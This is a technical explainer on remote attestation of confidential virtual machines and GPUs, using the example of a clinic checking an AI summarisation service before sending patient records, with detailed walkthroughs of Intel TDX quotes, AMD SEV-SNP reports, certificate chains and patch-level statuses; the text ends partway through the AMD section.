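# Remote attestation: how to verify a confidential computing server and its GPUs from a distance

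## What remote attestation is for and who takes part

Remote attestation is a procedure for finding out, over a network, which hardware, firmware and software a distant computer is running. The computer produces signed information about itself, and the party that requested this information uses it to decide whether to send data, hand over a key or refuse. A company can use the procedure to decide which laptops may join its network, and a manufacturer can use it to decide which devices may receive a machine-learning model. Remote attestation is also a core part of confidential computing, a set of processor features that protect data while a program is working on it. Disk and network encryption do not protect data during that stage, because a program normally has to decrypt data before computing with it.

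### The clinic's problem

Suppose a clinic wants to send patient records to an AI service that summarises them, and the service runs on a cloud provider's server. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines on a host) can read and change everything in their memory. So can anyone who controls the hypervisor, whether that is the cloud operator, a privileged insider or an intruder (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). Cloud providers respond with background checks, access audits and divided networks, but the clinic cannot tell from outside whether these work.

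Asking the server what it runs does not help much either, because a program returns whatever version number its author wrote into it. An intruder who replaces the program also controls the answer. The clinic needs an answer from a part of the machine that neither the service's software nor the cloud provider's can alter.

So the clinic will send records only if the service runs in an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and only if the clinic can check this before sending the first record. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gave the field its common vocabulary and mentions nearly the same case, a healthcare system that refuses to send electronic records to a system not known to be in a good state. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued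 the document as RFC 9334 in January 2023.

Remote attestation does not establish whether staff are allowed to put records into an AI tool. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) describes a US healthcare organisation that blocked a decision-support tool after a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. Attesting the server would not have shown whether the physician had permission.

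### Hashes, signatures and protected machines

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build two files with the same hash, so it works as a fingerprint for the file.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The signature establishes only the message's origin. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) observes that a machine cannot make a measurement true by signing it.

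A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular owner. Certificates can form a chain. For example, a processor maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the key of a single chip. A checker that already has the maker's public root key can follow the chain to verify the key of a chip it has never dealt with before.

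A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts, so that the machine's owner and operating system should not be able to read or alter it. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Intel's technology for this is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Existing applications run in a CVM without changes to their source code, whereas earlier TEEs that protected only part of a program required such changes. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs add an isolated environment on the GPU itself. *SoK: A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister et al., 2025) reports that the German certification body gematik requires TEEs for electronic patient records, so that the infrastructure provider has no technical means of reaching the keys.

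A measurement is a hash of code or configuration, recorded by something the measured code cannot alter. On AMD processors a small separate processor on the chip computes it while the CVM is being built, one page of memory at a time:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output. Each step takes in the digest from the previous step, so the final value depends on every byte loaded, where it was loaded and in what order. According to Asad and colleagues, this value typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, the operating system kernel, the initial files the kernel needs and the kernel's start-up options. It does not cover programs that the machine later reads from disk or downloads. This is a problem for the clinic because the AI software may well be one of those programs.

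### One attestation from request to decision

With these parts in hand, the exchange between the clinic and the AI service goes as follows.

1. The clinic's software asks a verifier, the service that will judge the evidence, for a nonce. This is a random value that nobody could have predicted. The clinic passes it on to the AI service.
2. Software inside the CVM creates a key pair and keeps the private key in encrypted memory. It then hashes the nonce together with the public key and places the hash in the report data, a 64-byte field that the CVM's software may fill as it likes.
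3. The TDX module, which is Intel's own code for managing CVMs on the processor, puts the report data into a report with the measurements, the firmware's security version numbers and the CVM's settings. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, checks that the report came from the same machine and signs it. Intel's name for the signed result is a quote. Each GPU signs a report of its own.
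4. The AI service sends the quote, the GPU reports and the public key to the clinic, and the clinic forwards them to the verifier without having to interpret them.
5. The verifier appraises the evidence. It checks the signatures and certificates, compares patch levels and measurements with values known to be acceptable, and confirms that the hash in the report data matches the nonce and the key. It signs its verdict, the attestation result, and usually gives it an expiry time.
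6. The clinic's software checks the verifier's signature and applies rules of its own. It might accept only one release of the AI service, for instance, even where the verifier's policy allows three.
7. If everything passes, the clinic encrypts the records so that only the holder of the CVM's private key can read them, and sends them.

The clinic can also leave steps 4 and 5 to the AI service, which fetches the verdict and presents it to the clinic like a passport.

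The nonce and the key are easy to leave out, and the signatures still verify without them. Without the nonce, an attacker could present an old quote from when the machine was sound. If the key is missing, the clinic would have good evidence about some machine but no reason to think its connection ends at that machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the same distinction, in that evidence establishes the properties of an environment, but something more has to tie those properties to the endpoint that receives the client's data.

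ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency, tells users to release secrets only after attestation has succeeded, because a tampered workload could leak them. RFC 9334 also starts from distrust, so the records stay where they are if the verifier cannot be reached, just as they would if attestation failed.

### The roles, and who has to trust whom

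RFC 9334 names each party and message in this exchange. It is an architecture, so it does not prescribe a network protocol or data format, and it applies to any make of processor.

| Role | In the clinic's case | What it sends | Whom it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | The CVM and its GPUs | Evidence, to the verifier, directly or through the relying party | The verifier, with details about the machine |
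| Verifier | A service the clinic chooses or runs | Attestation result, to the relying party, directly or through the attester | The manufacturers, the source of the reference values and its own administrator |
| Relying party | The clinic's software | No attestation message of its own; it acts on the result | The verifier and the clinic's administrator |
| Endorser | Intel and NVIDIA | Endorsements such as certificates, to the verifier | Sometimes the verifier |
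| Reference value provider | The AI service's developer for its own software; Intel and NVIDIA for theirs | Known-good measurements, to the verifier | Sometimes the verifier |
| Verifier owner | Whoever administers the verifier | Policy for appraising evidence, to the verifier | Sometimes the verifier |
| Relying party owner | The clinic's security administrator | Policy for appraising results, to the relying party | Sometimes the relying party |

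"Sometimes" in the last column applies when the message itself is confidential, such as a policy that would show an attacker what the defenders look for. One organisation may hold several roles. For example, a clinic that runs its own verifier is the relying party, the verifier and the owner of both. Intel is both an endorser and a reference value provider.

The clinic's software stores the verifier's public key, or the key of an authority that certifies the verifier, and trusted results are those that check against it. This assumes that nobody has broken into the verifier since the clinic stored the key. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that, for more assurance, the verifier first attest itself to the relying party. Either way, somebody has to set up the trust in advance, and *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) finds that newer proposals for carrying attestation between organisations also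 rely on such bilateral arrangements.

The verifier relies on the manufacturers in much the same way, and this trust is very broad. An Intel certificate shows that a quote came from a genuine Intel processor, even if that processor is in an attacker's possession. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that may not want every healthy laptop of a certain make on its network, only those it owns. A verifier can be stricter by storing the keys of particular machines, but it must then maintain a list of them.

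The developer of the AI service usually supplies the reference value, the measurement that counts as good, so the clinic compares the service with a value from the company it is checking. Others can test that value if the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the same image from it. When the code is proprietary, the relying party normally just trusts the developer. *Attestable Audit* (2026) notes this and proposes a design that instead treats the developer as a possible adversary who may present forged or outdated reference values.

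The roles are separated mainly so that the party that judges the measurements is neither the machine that produced them nor the party that acts on the verdict. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) treats this separation as the architecture's main contribution. On the usual account, the cloud provider needs no trusted role, but actual offerings fall short of that. Eisoldt and colleagues examined the confidential computing products of the market-leading providers in 2025 and found that all the major providers kept control over critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervened in the attestation process itself. A clinic that fills in the table for its own supplier may therefore have to enter the cloud provider in several rows.

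### Attesters made of layers and parts

RFC 9334 divides the attester into at least two parts: a target environment, which somebody wants to know about, and an attesting environment, which measures the target and signs the findings. The target must not be able to tamper with the attesting environment, or it could forge a good report about itself.

In a layered attester, each layer measures the next. The standard example is a computer with start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The start-up code measures the bootloader before running it. The bootloader then does the same for the kernel, which could in turn measure an application. Each layer must be unable to change what the layer below recorded about it. Nothing measures the start-up code, so the verifier has only the manufacturer's endorsement to rely on. The start-up code is therefore a root of trust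 in the architecture.

Which layers an attestation covers matters a great deal to the clinic. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, divide the attestation of a CVM into four levels, which are the physical processor, the firmware, the kernel, and the remaining software up to the application. They write that deployed CVM attestations, in their most basic form, focus on the processor and the firmware and give assurance only about the state at launch. The program that will read the patient records is at the fourth level, so even a correct verdict on only the processor and the firmware would give the clinic no information about that program.

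A composite attester consists of several attesters side by side, each with its own evidence, and its trustworthiness depends on all of them. Birkholz and colleagues describe a large network router in which every slot produces evidence and one main slot, the lead attester, collects it and passes it to the verifier. A server with a TDX processor and NVIDIA GPUs has a similar structure, but there is no settled way to combine the evidence from its parts. Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026) note in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* that attesting a whole server today takes a separate transaction for every device, and that no single signed document covers the platform. Under their proposal, a lead attester would sign such a document. The proposal is for the server's operator, however, and does not cover attestation by a tenant such as the AI service.

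Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have written a draft specifically for the clinic's combination of a TDX CVM and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a format for one verdict on the CVM and its GPUs together. Under the draft, the relying party releases secrets only when the verifier has established that every component is sound and that the components belong together. The draft also assumes that the set of components stays fixed after the machine starts, so plugging in another GPU voids the verdict. Both of these composite proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that have no authority as standards and expire after six months.

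### What a passed check claims

A passed check supports the fairly narrow claim that this hardware signed a report that this software started with these settings. For an AMD report, according to Asad and colleagues, this means that the hardware is genuine and has a specific firmware version, that the CVM launched with a specific set of bytes, and that the CVM's software supplied the contents of the report data.

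All of these are required. ANSSI separates the integrity of the TEE (a genuine, patched processor with its protection switched on) from the integrity of the code, and notes that evidence for the TEE alone shows only that a TEE somewhere produced the report. The code the clinic cares about could be running unprotected on another machine.

Attestation does not establish whether the software is trustworthy. A measurement identifies a program but does not describe its behaviour, so it can be accurate even if the image contains a backdoor. A kernel bug is as exploitable inside a CVM as on any other Linux system. If the service's own code logs every patient record and sends the log to an advertiser, attestation will still pass as long as the code's hash matches the one the developer supplied. An intruder who gets in after launch does not change the launch measurement, and secrets may also leak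 through side channels, such as the timing of operations that the hypervisor can observe.

The evidence also does not establish where the machine is located. This matters because the vendors' guarantees do not cover attacks by someone with physical access to the hardware.

The sources differ in tone on how much protection is left. Asad and colleagues, who work for a company that sells confidential computing, describe a smaller and more clearly defined set of parties to trust than in an ordinary cloud. ANSSI recommends CVMs as an extra layer of defence, but says that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks, and that researchers have regularly bypassed its protections over ten years. It says anyone worried about such an administrator should move to a provider they trust or to dedicated hardware on premises they control. The two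 positions are compatible, because Asad and colleagues describe what the design is meant to do, while ANSSI is judging how well it has held up. In either case, the clinic still has to trust the processor and GPU makers, the developer of the AI service, and anyone who can open the server's case.

RFC 9334 distinguishes trustworthiness from trust. Attestation provides information about the server's trustworthiness, and the clinic decides whether to trust the server.

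### The checks ahead of the clinic

Before it sends anything, a careful clinic works through these checks, roughly in this order:

1. Read the quote and find out what each field in it records.
2. Check the signature, the certificates behind it and the patch level of the processor's firmware.
3. Decide which measurements to accept, and on whose word.
4. Choose a verifier and learn to read its verdicts.
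5. Check the evidence from each GPU.
6. Confirm that the GPUs and the processor belong to the same machine.
7. Tie the evidence to a key, and the key to the encrypted connection.
8. Rule out evidence relayed from another machine, and connections diverted to one.
9. Repeat the checks often enough while the service runs.
10. Allow for forged evidence and for not knowing where the server is.
11. Test its own checking software for mistakes.

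## Reading what the processor signed

The clinic first reads the evidence. Most of a TDX quote consists of hashes that nobody can judge by eye, but a few fields can be enough to rule out a server. It helps to know which component supplied each field, because some of the values come from software inside the CVM, or even from the cloud provider.

### How a TDX server makes a quote

Before the first request, the server prepares a key for signing quotes. The quoting enclave, a program isolated with Intel's older SGX technology, generates a 256-bit elliptic-curve key pair called the attestation key and keeps the private half secret (Intel, 2023). Another Intel enclave checks that the quoting enclave runs on the same machine, then signs a statement containing a hash of the public half, using a key unique to the processor and its patch level. Intel issues a certificate for that key.

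Each request then goes through these steps:

1. Software in the CVM passes 64 bytes of report data to the TDX module.
2. The TDX module collects the CVM's measurements and calls a processor instruction. The instruction adds the measurement of the TDX module itself and protects the whole with a message authentication code (MAC). A MAC works like a signature, except that checking it requires a secret key. Only an enclave on the same machine can use that key.
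3. The CVM sends this local report to the quoting enclave. SGX enclaves cannot run inside a TDX CVM, so the report has to leave the CVM over a channel that the cloud provider supplies.
4. The quoting enclave checks the MAC and signs the report with the attestation key.

The provider can block the report in transit but can't change it without invalidating the MAC. The clinic can't use the local report, because it can't check a MAC made on someone else's machine. If the AI service mistakenly sends a local report instead of a quote, the clinic should reject it.

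### The fields of a quote

In version 4 of Intel's format, a quote has a 48-byte header, a 584-byte body, a 4-byte length field and a signature section of variable size. The header gives the format version, the type of key and the type of TEE (hexadecimal 81 for TDX). The signature is 64 bytes long and uses ECDSA on the P-256 curve. Version 5 has a separate body layout for the newer TDX 1.5, so software that checks quotes has to read the version number first.

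The draft profile by Kostal and colleagues includes a sample attestation result for a TDX CVM with an NVIDIA GPU, which is close to what the clinic would receive. The sample shows the fields of the quote's body in hexadecimal, with two digits per byte.

| Field | Bytes | Contents | Value in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 | Security version numbers of the TDX components, one per byte | 02 01 06, then zeros |
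| MRSEAM | 48 | Hash of the TDX module | 7bf06328… |
| MRSIGNERSEAM | 48 | Signer of the TDX module; zero for Intel's own | zeros |
| SEAMATTRIBUTES | 8 | Settings of the TDX module | zeros |
| TDATTRIBUTES | 8 | Settings of the CVM, including the debug bit | zeros |
| XFAM | 8 | Extended processor features the CVM may use | e7 18 06, then zeros |
| MRTD | 48 | Hash of the CVM's initial contents | 75f3acc2… |
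| MRCONFIGID | 48 | Identifier for the CVM's configuration | 018779f3… |
| MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | 48 each | Identifiers for the owner and the owner's configuration | zeros |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 each | Hashes that software extends at run time | four non-zero values |
| REPORTDATA | 64 | Whatever the CVM's software supplied | b4ee5ceb… |

**The attributes** are a good place to start because a single wrong bit is enough to reject the CVM. Bit 0 indicates debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read the CVM's private memory, so the patient records would be exposed even though the quote was genuine. Intel treats a CVM as untrusted if any of the lowest eight bits is set, and says it should receive no production secrets. None of these bits is set in the sample.

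All zeros may still be the wrong setting, though. If bit 28, SEPT_VE_DISABLE, is off and the CVM touches a memory page it has not yet accepted, the processor can raise an exception that the CVM's own software must handle. Intel gives this bit as an example of a setting that matters for the Linux kernel. The guest in the sample is Debian Linux, and the bit is off. Whether that is a weakness depends on the rest of the software in the CVM, so the clinic would have to ask the provider.

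**The version numbers** are easy to misread because Intel stores integers with the least significant byte first. The TDX module's security version, given elsewhere in the sample as decimal 258 (0102 in hexadecimal), appears as 02 01 at the start of TEE_TCB_SVN. Reading those bytes in printed order gives 513. Reversing the bytes of XFAM in the same way gives 0618e7, in which bits 17 and 18 allow the CVM to use Intel's matrix instructions. Whether version 258 is recent enough depends on Intel's published patch levels, which the next check covers.

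**MRTD** is final once the CVM starts. Like MRSEAM, it means something only next to a reference value.

**The RTMRs** change while the CVM runs. Software can add to one but cannot overwrite it. Phala, a company that hosts applications in CVMs, gives the rule for RTMR3:

new RTMR3 = SHA-384(old RTMR3 ‖ SHA-384(event))

The sign ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. AMD's launch measurement uses the same chaining. To check the result, a verifier also needs the event log, so that it can apply the formula to each entry in order and compare the outcome with the signed register. By convention, the CVM's virtual firmware extends RTMR0 and RTMR1, while the operating system and later software extend RTMR2 and RTMR3. Intel says to ask the workload's owner how to interpret RTMR3. Phala, for example, uses it for the hash of the application's configuration file and a few identifiers. A register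 like this is only as reliable as the software that extends it, since a compromised kernel can log a harmless program and run a different one.

**MRCONFIGID** is a label that the hardware does not compute. In the sample, it is the byte 01, then 32 bytes, then 15 zero bytes. That looks like a format marker followed by a SHA-256 hash, but only the party that defined the label could confirm this.

The sample also lists a 16-byte identifier for the physical platform and two sets of SGX version numbers among the evidence. The verifier gets these from the processor's certificate, not the quote's body.

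The verifier copied all these values and signed the copies. A clinic that wants to check them needs the original quote, which the draft allows a verifier to include but does not require. The sample has placeholder text where the quote would be, so its fields are useful only for reading practice.

### The AMD report

On AMD servers, the secure processor that measured the CVM at launch also builds and signs the report, with no quoting enclave involved. The CVM sends its request through the hypervisor as an encrypted, numbered message, so the hypervisor can't read it or replay an old one. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines a 1,184-byte report, the first 672 bytes of which are signed using ECDSA on the P-384 curve with SHA-384. The signature consists of two numbers, each stored in 72 bytes although P-384 needs only 48. Each number is stored with its least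 significant byte first, the reverse of the order many cryptographic libraries expect.

| Field | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| POLICY | 8 | What the hypervisor may do with this CVM |
| VMPL | 4 | Privilege level inside the CVM that the report is for |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 | Whatever the CVM's software supplied |
| MEASUREMENT | 48 | Launch measurement |
| HOST_DATA | 32 | Whatever the hypervisor supplied at launch |
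| REPORT_ID | 32 | Identifier of this CVM instance |
| CHIP_ID | 64 | Identifier of the chip, or zeros if the host masks it |
| CURRENT_TCB, REPORTED_TCB, COMMITTED_TCB, LAUNCH_TCB | 8 each | Four sets of security version numbers |

AMD's policy serves the same purpose as Intel's attributes. Bit 19 allows debugging and should be zero. Bit 18 allows a migration agent, a separate CVM that can move this one to another machine. AMD says the relying party must trust such an agent too, so if the report names one, the clinic should also check the agent's own report.

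Host data comes from the party the clinic is trying not to trust. The signature shows only that the value has not changed since launch. The value is useful when the clinic knows in advance what it should be.

The four TCB fields exist because AMD lets an operator update the firmware while CVMs are running. CURRENT_TCB is the level running now. COMMITTED_TCB is the level the operator has made permanent, since an operator can also install an update provisionally and go back to the old version. LAUNCH_TCB is the level at which the CVM started or arrived from another machine. REPORTED_TCB is the level the secure processor derives the signing key from. The hypervisor may set it lower than the installed level, for instance to give customers time to fetch new certificates, but never higher. Each field's layout depends on the processor generation. The lowest byte is the bootloader's version on the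 chips codenamed Milan and Genoa, but belongs to a different firmware component on Turin.

The secure processor can sign a report with either the VCEK, which is derived from secrets in the individual chip, or the VLEK, which is derived from a seed that AMD keeps for each cloud provider. A flag in the report shows which key applies. enclaive, which sells confidential computing software, says that AWS uses the VLEK and that Azure and Google use the VCEK.

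Carelessly written checking software can mishandle two kinds of report. The hypervisor can switch off signing, in which case the signature field contains zeros. It can also request a report on a CVM without any software in the CVM taking part. The secure processor signs this second kind, but sets the VMPL field to hexadecimal ffffffff and fills the report data with zeros. Software that checks only the signature and the measurement would accept it.

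The report format also keeps changing. NewReleases' *github google/go-sev-guest v0.14.0*, which covers Google's parsing library, lists version 3 of the report under AMD's revision 1.57 and new fields for security mitigations under revision 1.58. The library now accepts versions 2 to 5, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev.

### What Azure adds

In the exchange described earlier, the AI service put a hash of the nonce and its public key directly into the report data. It cannot do this on Azure, where Microsoft runs its own software layer, the paravisor, inside the CVM. The paravisor provides a virtual TPM. A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is usually a chip that keeps hashes in registers called PCRs and signs their values on request. Software extends a PCR much as it extends an RTMR. As the guest boots, each stage records the next one in the PCRs, so the TPM's signature can cover parts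 of the boot that come after the launch measurement.

Anyone can run a software TPM, however, so its signature is worth nothing until something connects its key to the CVM. Intel explains in a tutorial for its own verification service that the paravisor creates this key. Microsoft puts the public half into a block of text called the runtime claims, and the hash of that block goes into the report data. A checker therefore has to:

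1. verify the quote or AMD report;
2. hash the runtime claims and compare the result with the report data;
3. take the TPM's public key from the claims and verify the TPM's signature with it;
4. compare the PCRs with acceptable values.

Without the second step, the TPM could be running on an attacker's laptop. *Crate az_tdx_vtpm*, the Docs.rs documentation for a library that fetches this evidence for TDX, says the verifying software must make this connection itself.

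The AI service's own 64 bytes go into the runtime claims as user_data and reach the hardware evidence only through the hash. The clinic's software therefore has to look for its nonce and key in user_data. The library described in Docs.rs' *az-cvm-vtpm 0.7.3* writes the bytes to the TPM, then waits three seconds to avoid picking up a stale report. According to enclaive, customers on AWS and Google can fill the report data of an AMD report directly.

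The claims can be hashed with SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512, and the checker has to read which one applies. According to enclaive, Azure uses half of the 64-byte report data field, which fits a SHA-256 hash. The report data in the sample token fills all 64 bytes, as a SHA-512 hash would.

Google's CVMs also have a virtual TPM. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM vTPM non-volatile storage contents*, the TPM stores certificates for its attestation keys. The clinic would still have to find out whether anything connects those keys to the processor.

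### AWS Nitro and Arm CCA

AWS Nitro Enclaves and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) produce similar evidence in other formats. A Nitro enclave is a small virtual machine that AWS's hypervisor isolates from the customer's main one. Its attestation document has separate PCRs for the whole image, the kernel and the application, and optional fields for a nonce, a public key and other data. The document is signed with ECDSA on P-384, and the certificates lead to AWS, so the clinic has to trust AWS as both cloud provider and manufacturer. An Arm CCA token has two signed parts, one for the hardware and firmware and one for the CVM. The CVM part contains an initial measurement like MRTD, four extendable ones like the RTMRs and a 64-byte challenge. The hardware part includes a hash of the key that signs the CVM part, the same kind of link Azure makes to its TPM.

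### How far up the evidence reaches

The table matches the four attestation levels of Thijsman and colleagues to the fields above. The match is approximate because it depends on how the developer built the image.

| Level | What it covers | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The processor and its security engine | Signature and certificates | Signature, certificates and chip identifier |
| 2 | Microcode, TEE firmware and the CVM's virtual firmware | Version numbers, MRSEAM, MRTD | TCB versions, launch measurement |
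| 3 | The guest's kernel | RTMR1 and RTMR2, or a virtual TPM | Launch measurement if it includes the kernel, otherwise a virtual TPM |
| 4 | System services, language runtimes and the application | RTMR3 or a virtual TPM, if something extends them | A virtual TPM, if something extends it |

The hardware provides the lower levels, but the upper ones depend on each start-up stage measuring the next. If a stage fails to do so, everything after it is missing from the evidence. This is why a talk at FOSDEM (2026), a conference for open-source developers, presents cloud attestation as two steps, with the CPU evidence covering the initial state and the virtual TPM covering what happens after the machine is switched on. TDX is a partial exception because of its RTMRs.

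The provider also decides how much of this evidence a customer can get. Thijsman and colleagues write that providers do not always expose evidence for the whole stack, and that customers can often see little or none of the code that actually runs. They argue that a customer who does not want to take the provider's word must be able to check every link, which requires open formats and, preferably, open source code for the firmware, bootloaders and verification services.

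The sample token's TPM evidence covers PCRs 0 to 7, which by convention are for firmware and boot settings. The operating system uses the registers from 8 upwards. The program that would read the patient records could still appear in RTMR3, which is not zero, so something has extended it. But the token includes no event log. The clinic would have to get the log from the AI service, replay it against the signed register, and check whether the program is in it.

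## Checking the signature, the certificates and the patch level

The fields of a quote can be trusted only if a genuine Intel processor signed them, and even a genuine processor may be running firmware with known vulnerabilities. The clinic's verifier therefore traces the signature back to Intel, then compares the firmware's version numbers with Intel's latest fixes. The GPUs need a separate check because their certificates lead to NVIDIA.

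### From an Intel quote to Intel's root key

A quote normally arrives with its signature, the public attestation key, a signed statement about the quoting enclave and a set of certificates. The verifier works through them in this order:

1. It checks the signature on the quote with the attestation key. This shows little by itself, since anyone can generate a key pair and sign an invented quote.
2. It checks the statement about the quoting enclave, which has to contain a hash of the attestation key. The signature on the statement has to verify with the key in the platform's certificate, which Intel calls the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).
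3. It compares the quoting enclave with the identity that Intel publishes. The signer, the product number and two groups of settings have to match. In Intel's samples the TDX quoting enclave has product number 2 and the SGX one has 1, so a quote from the wrong enclave fails here.
4. It follows the PCK certificate to one of two intermediate authorities, the Processor CA or the Platform CA, and from there to Intel's root certificate. The root has to match a copy that the verifier already holds, because an attacker could send a home-made root along with a home-made quote.
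5. It looks for the certificates on Intel's revocation lists. The intermediate authority lists the PCK certificates that Intel has withdrawn, and the root authority does the same for the intermediates.

The verifier runs these checks on files from a machine it does not yet trust. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing verifiers parse them with large C and C++ libraries such as OpenSSL, whose certificate parser has had flaws that let attackers run code remotely. One such bug could corrupt a verifier's verdicts on every type of hardware it supports. The paper's alternative runs the parsing and certificate checks in a sandbox, which added less than 3 milliseconds for AMD reports when the host accelerated the cryptography.

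### Collateral and its expiry dates

Collateral is the signed vendor data that a verifier needs in addition to the quote. For TDX it consists of the revocation lists, the identity of the quoting enclave and a list of patch levels called TCB Info. Intel signs the identity and TCB Info with a separate key, whose certificate leads to the same root.

Because of the signatures, the verifier can take collateral from anyone, including the cloud provider. The provider cannot alter it, but could supply an old copy in which a vulnerable patch level still counts as current. There are two defences against this:

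- TCB Info and the enclave identity each have an issue date and a date for the next update, 30 days apart in Intel's samples. The verifier should reject a file once the second date has passed.
- Both files also have an evaluation number, which Intel raises when it changes the rules. A file can be unexpired and already superseded, so the verifier should insist on a minimum number as well.

The expiry date of the PCK certificate can't replace a check of the patch level, because firmware can become unsafe many times before the certificate expires. Intel's sample certificate, for example, is valid for seven years, from July 2020 to July 2027.

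Verifiers must cache collateral. According to Intel's *Infrastructure setup*, the terms of use forbid production systems from requesting it on demand and allow direct requests only for low-frequency testing. The clinic should ask how often its verifier refreshes the cache, because the risk from stale collateral grows the longer a service runs.

### Working out a patch level

Each TCB Info file covers one type of platform, which the verifier identifies by a six-byte code in the PCK certificate. The file lists TCB levels, best first. Each level consists of minimum version numbers for 16 SGX components, 16 TDX components and the PCE, the enclave that signed the statement about the quoting enclave. The verifier goes down the list and stops at the first level where the platform meets every minimum.

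The table compares a server with the two levels in Intel's sample file from April 2022. The server's TDX numbers come from Kostal and colleagues' sample token, and its other numbers are made up.

| Component | Where the server's number comes from | Server | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX 1 and 2, microcode | PCK certificate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| SGX 3, start-up module | PCK certificate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
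| SGX 4 to 6, BIOS | PCK certificate | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| SGX 8, loader for the TDX module | PCK certificate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other SGX components | PCK certificate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PCE | PCK certificate | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| TDX, third byte, microcode | Quote | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Status | | | UpToDate | OutOfDate |

The server meets all the SGX minimums of the first level, but its PCE number is 10 and the level requires 11. Its higher BIOS number does not make up for the shortfall, so the verifier moves on to the second level. The server's PCE and TDX numbers meet that level's minimums, so the platform's status is OutOfDate. If one of the microcode numbers had been 0, the server would have matched neither level, and Intel would regard the platform as unsupported.

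The verifier checks the first two bytes of the TDX numbers, 02 and 01, separately from the rest. The first is the TDX module's security version, 2, and the second is its major version, 1, so the 258 they gave when read together is not a patch level. Intel's *PCS V3 V4 migration guide* describes a separate list for modules with major version 1 or above, which means TDX 1.5 and later. The verifier finds the entry for major version 1 and compares the module's security version with the levels there. If UpToDate required at least 4, for example, this module would get a lower level. The 2022 sample file has no entry for major version 1, so a strict verifier using that file would report the module as unsupported.

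The quoting enclave has a status too, which makes three in all. It is safest to go by the worst of them.

A server can also get a poor status even after its operator has installed the patch. On machines with several processor packages, the operator has to send Intel an updated manifest after certain security updates. Until then, Intel may have no certificate for the new patch level, and the server may have to keep using its old certificate.

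### Which statuses to accept, and for how long

Intel publishes each change to the patch levels on two schedules. The "early" version usually appears on the day Intel discloses the flaws, and the "standard" version commonly follows 12 months after disclosure. A verifier that does not specify a version gets the standard one. That verifier can therefore rate a server UpToDate even if the server lacks a fix for a flaw that Intel disclosed eleven months earlier.

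The clinic should find out which version its verifier uses. Early collateral is better for patient records, but many servers would fail on the first day, because the fix may have to pass through the server's manufacturer and wait for a restart. Intel now lets a verifier request a particular evaluation number between the standard and early ones, so a clinic could, for example, move to each new number 30 days after it appears. In the draft by Kostal and colleagues, the verdict includes the evaluation number, the date of the matched level and the relevant advisories, so the clinic can check which rules the verifier applied.

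Intel defines the statuses but sets no time limits for accepting them. The last two columns below are suggestions for a service that handles patient records.

| Status | Meaning | Reason to accept | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has every fix that this version of the collateral enforces | No enforced fix is missing | Until the collateral expires or the clinic adopts a new evaluation number |
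| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but the protected software may need its own defences | The platform is already at a current level, so refusing could exclude every server of that type | While the developer can show that each release has the defences in the listed advisories |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but a platform setting may need to change | The setting may not affect this service | Until the provider can change it |
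| OutOfDate | At least one enforced fix is missing | The flaw may be minor, or the provider may be halfway through an update | Days or a few weeks, with a fixed end date |
| Revoked | The platform is not trustworthy | None | Never |

Two more statuses are combinations, ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded and OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded. The conditions for both parts apply to them.

A ConfigurationNeeded status is awkward because the evidence may not show how the provider has configured the platform. The clinic would then have to trust the provider's account of the settings, which attestation is meant to make unnecessary.

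Exceptions should name an advisory as well as a status. A policy that accepts OutOfDate in general because today's missing fix is trivial will also accept the next missing fix, however serious. According to Intel's documentation, a relying party may treat an out-of-date platform as current if the only missing fixes are for very low-severity issues and it accepts the risk. A simpler sample policy in *TCB status*, the documentation for the atlas_rs software library, accepts only UpToDate in production and adds SWHardeningNeeded and OutOfDate during development.

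### AMD's chain

If the AI service ran on an AMD server, the verifier would follow a shorter chain, because the chip's secure processor signs the report directly. The steps are:

1. Read which key signed the report, a VCEK or a VLEK, and get the certificate for it.
2. Check the signature on the report with that certificate.
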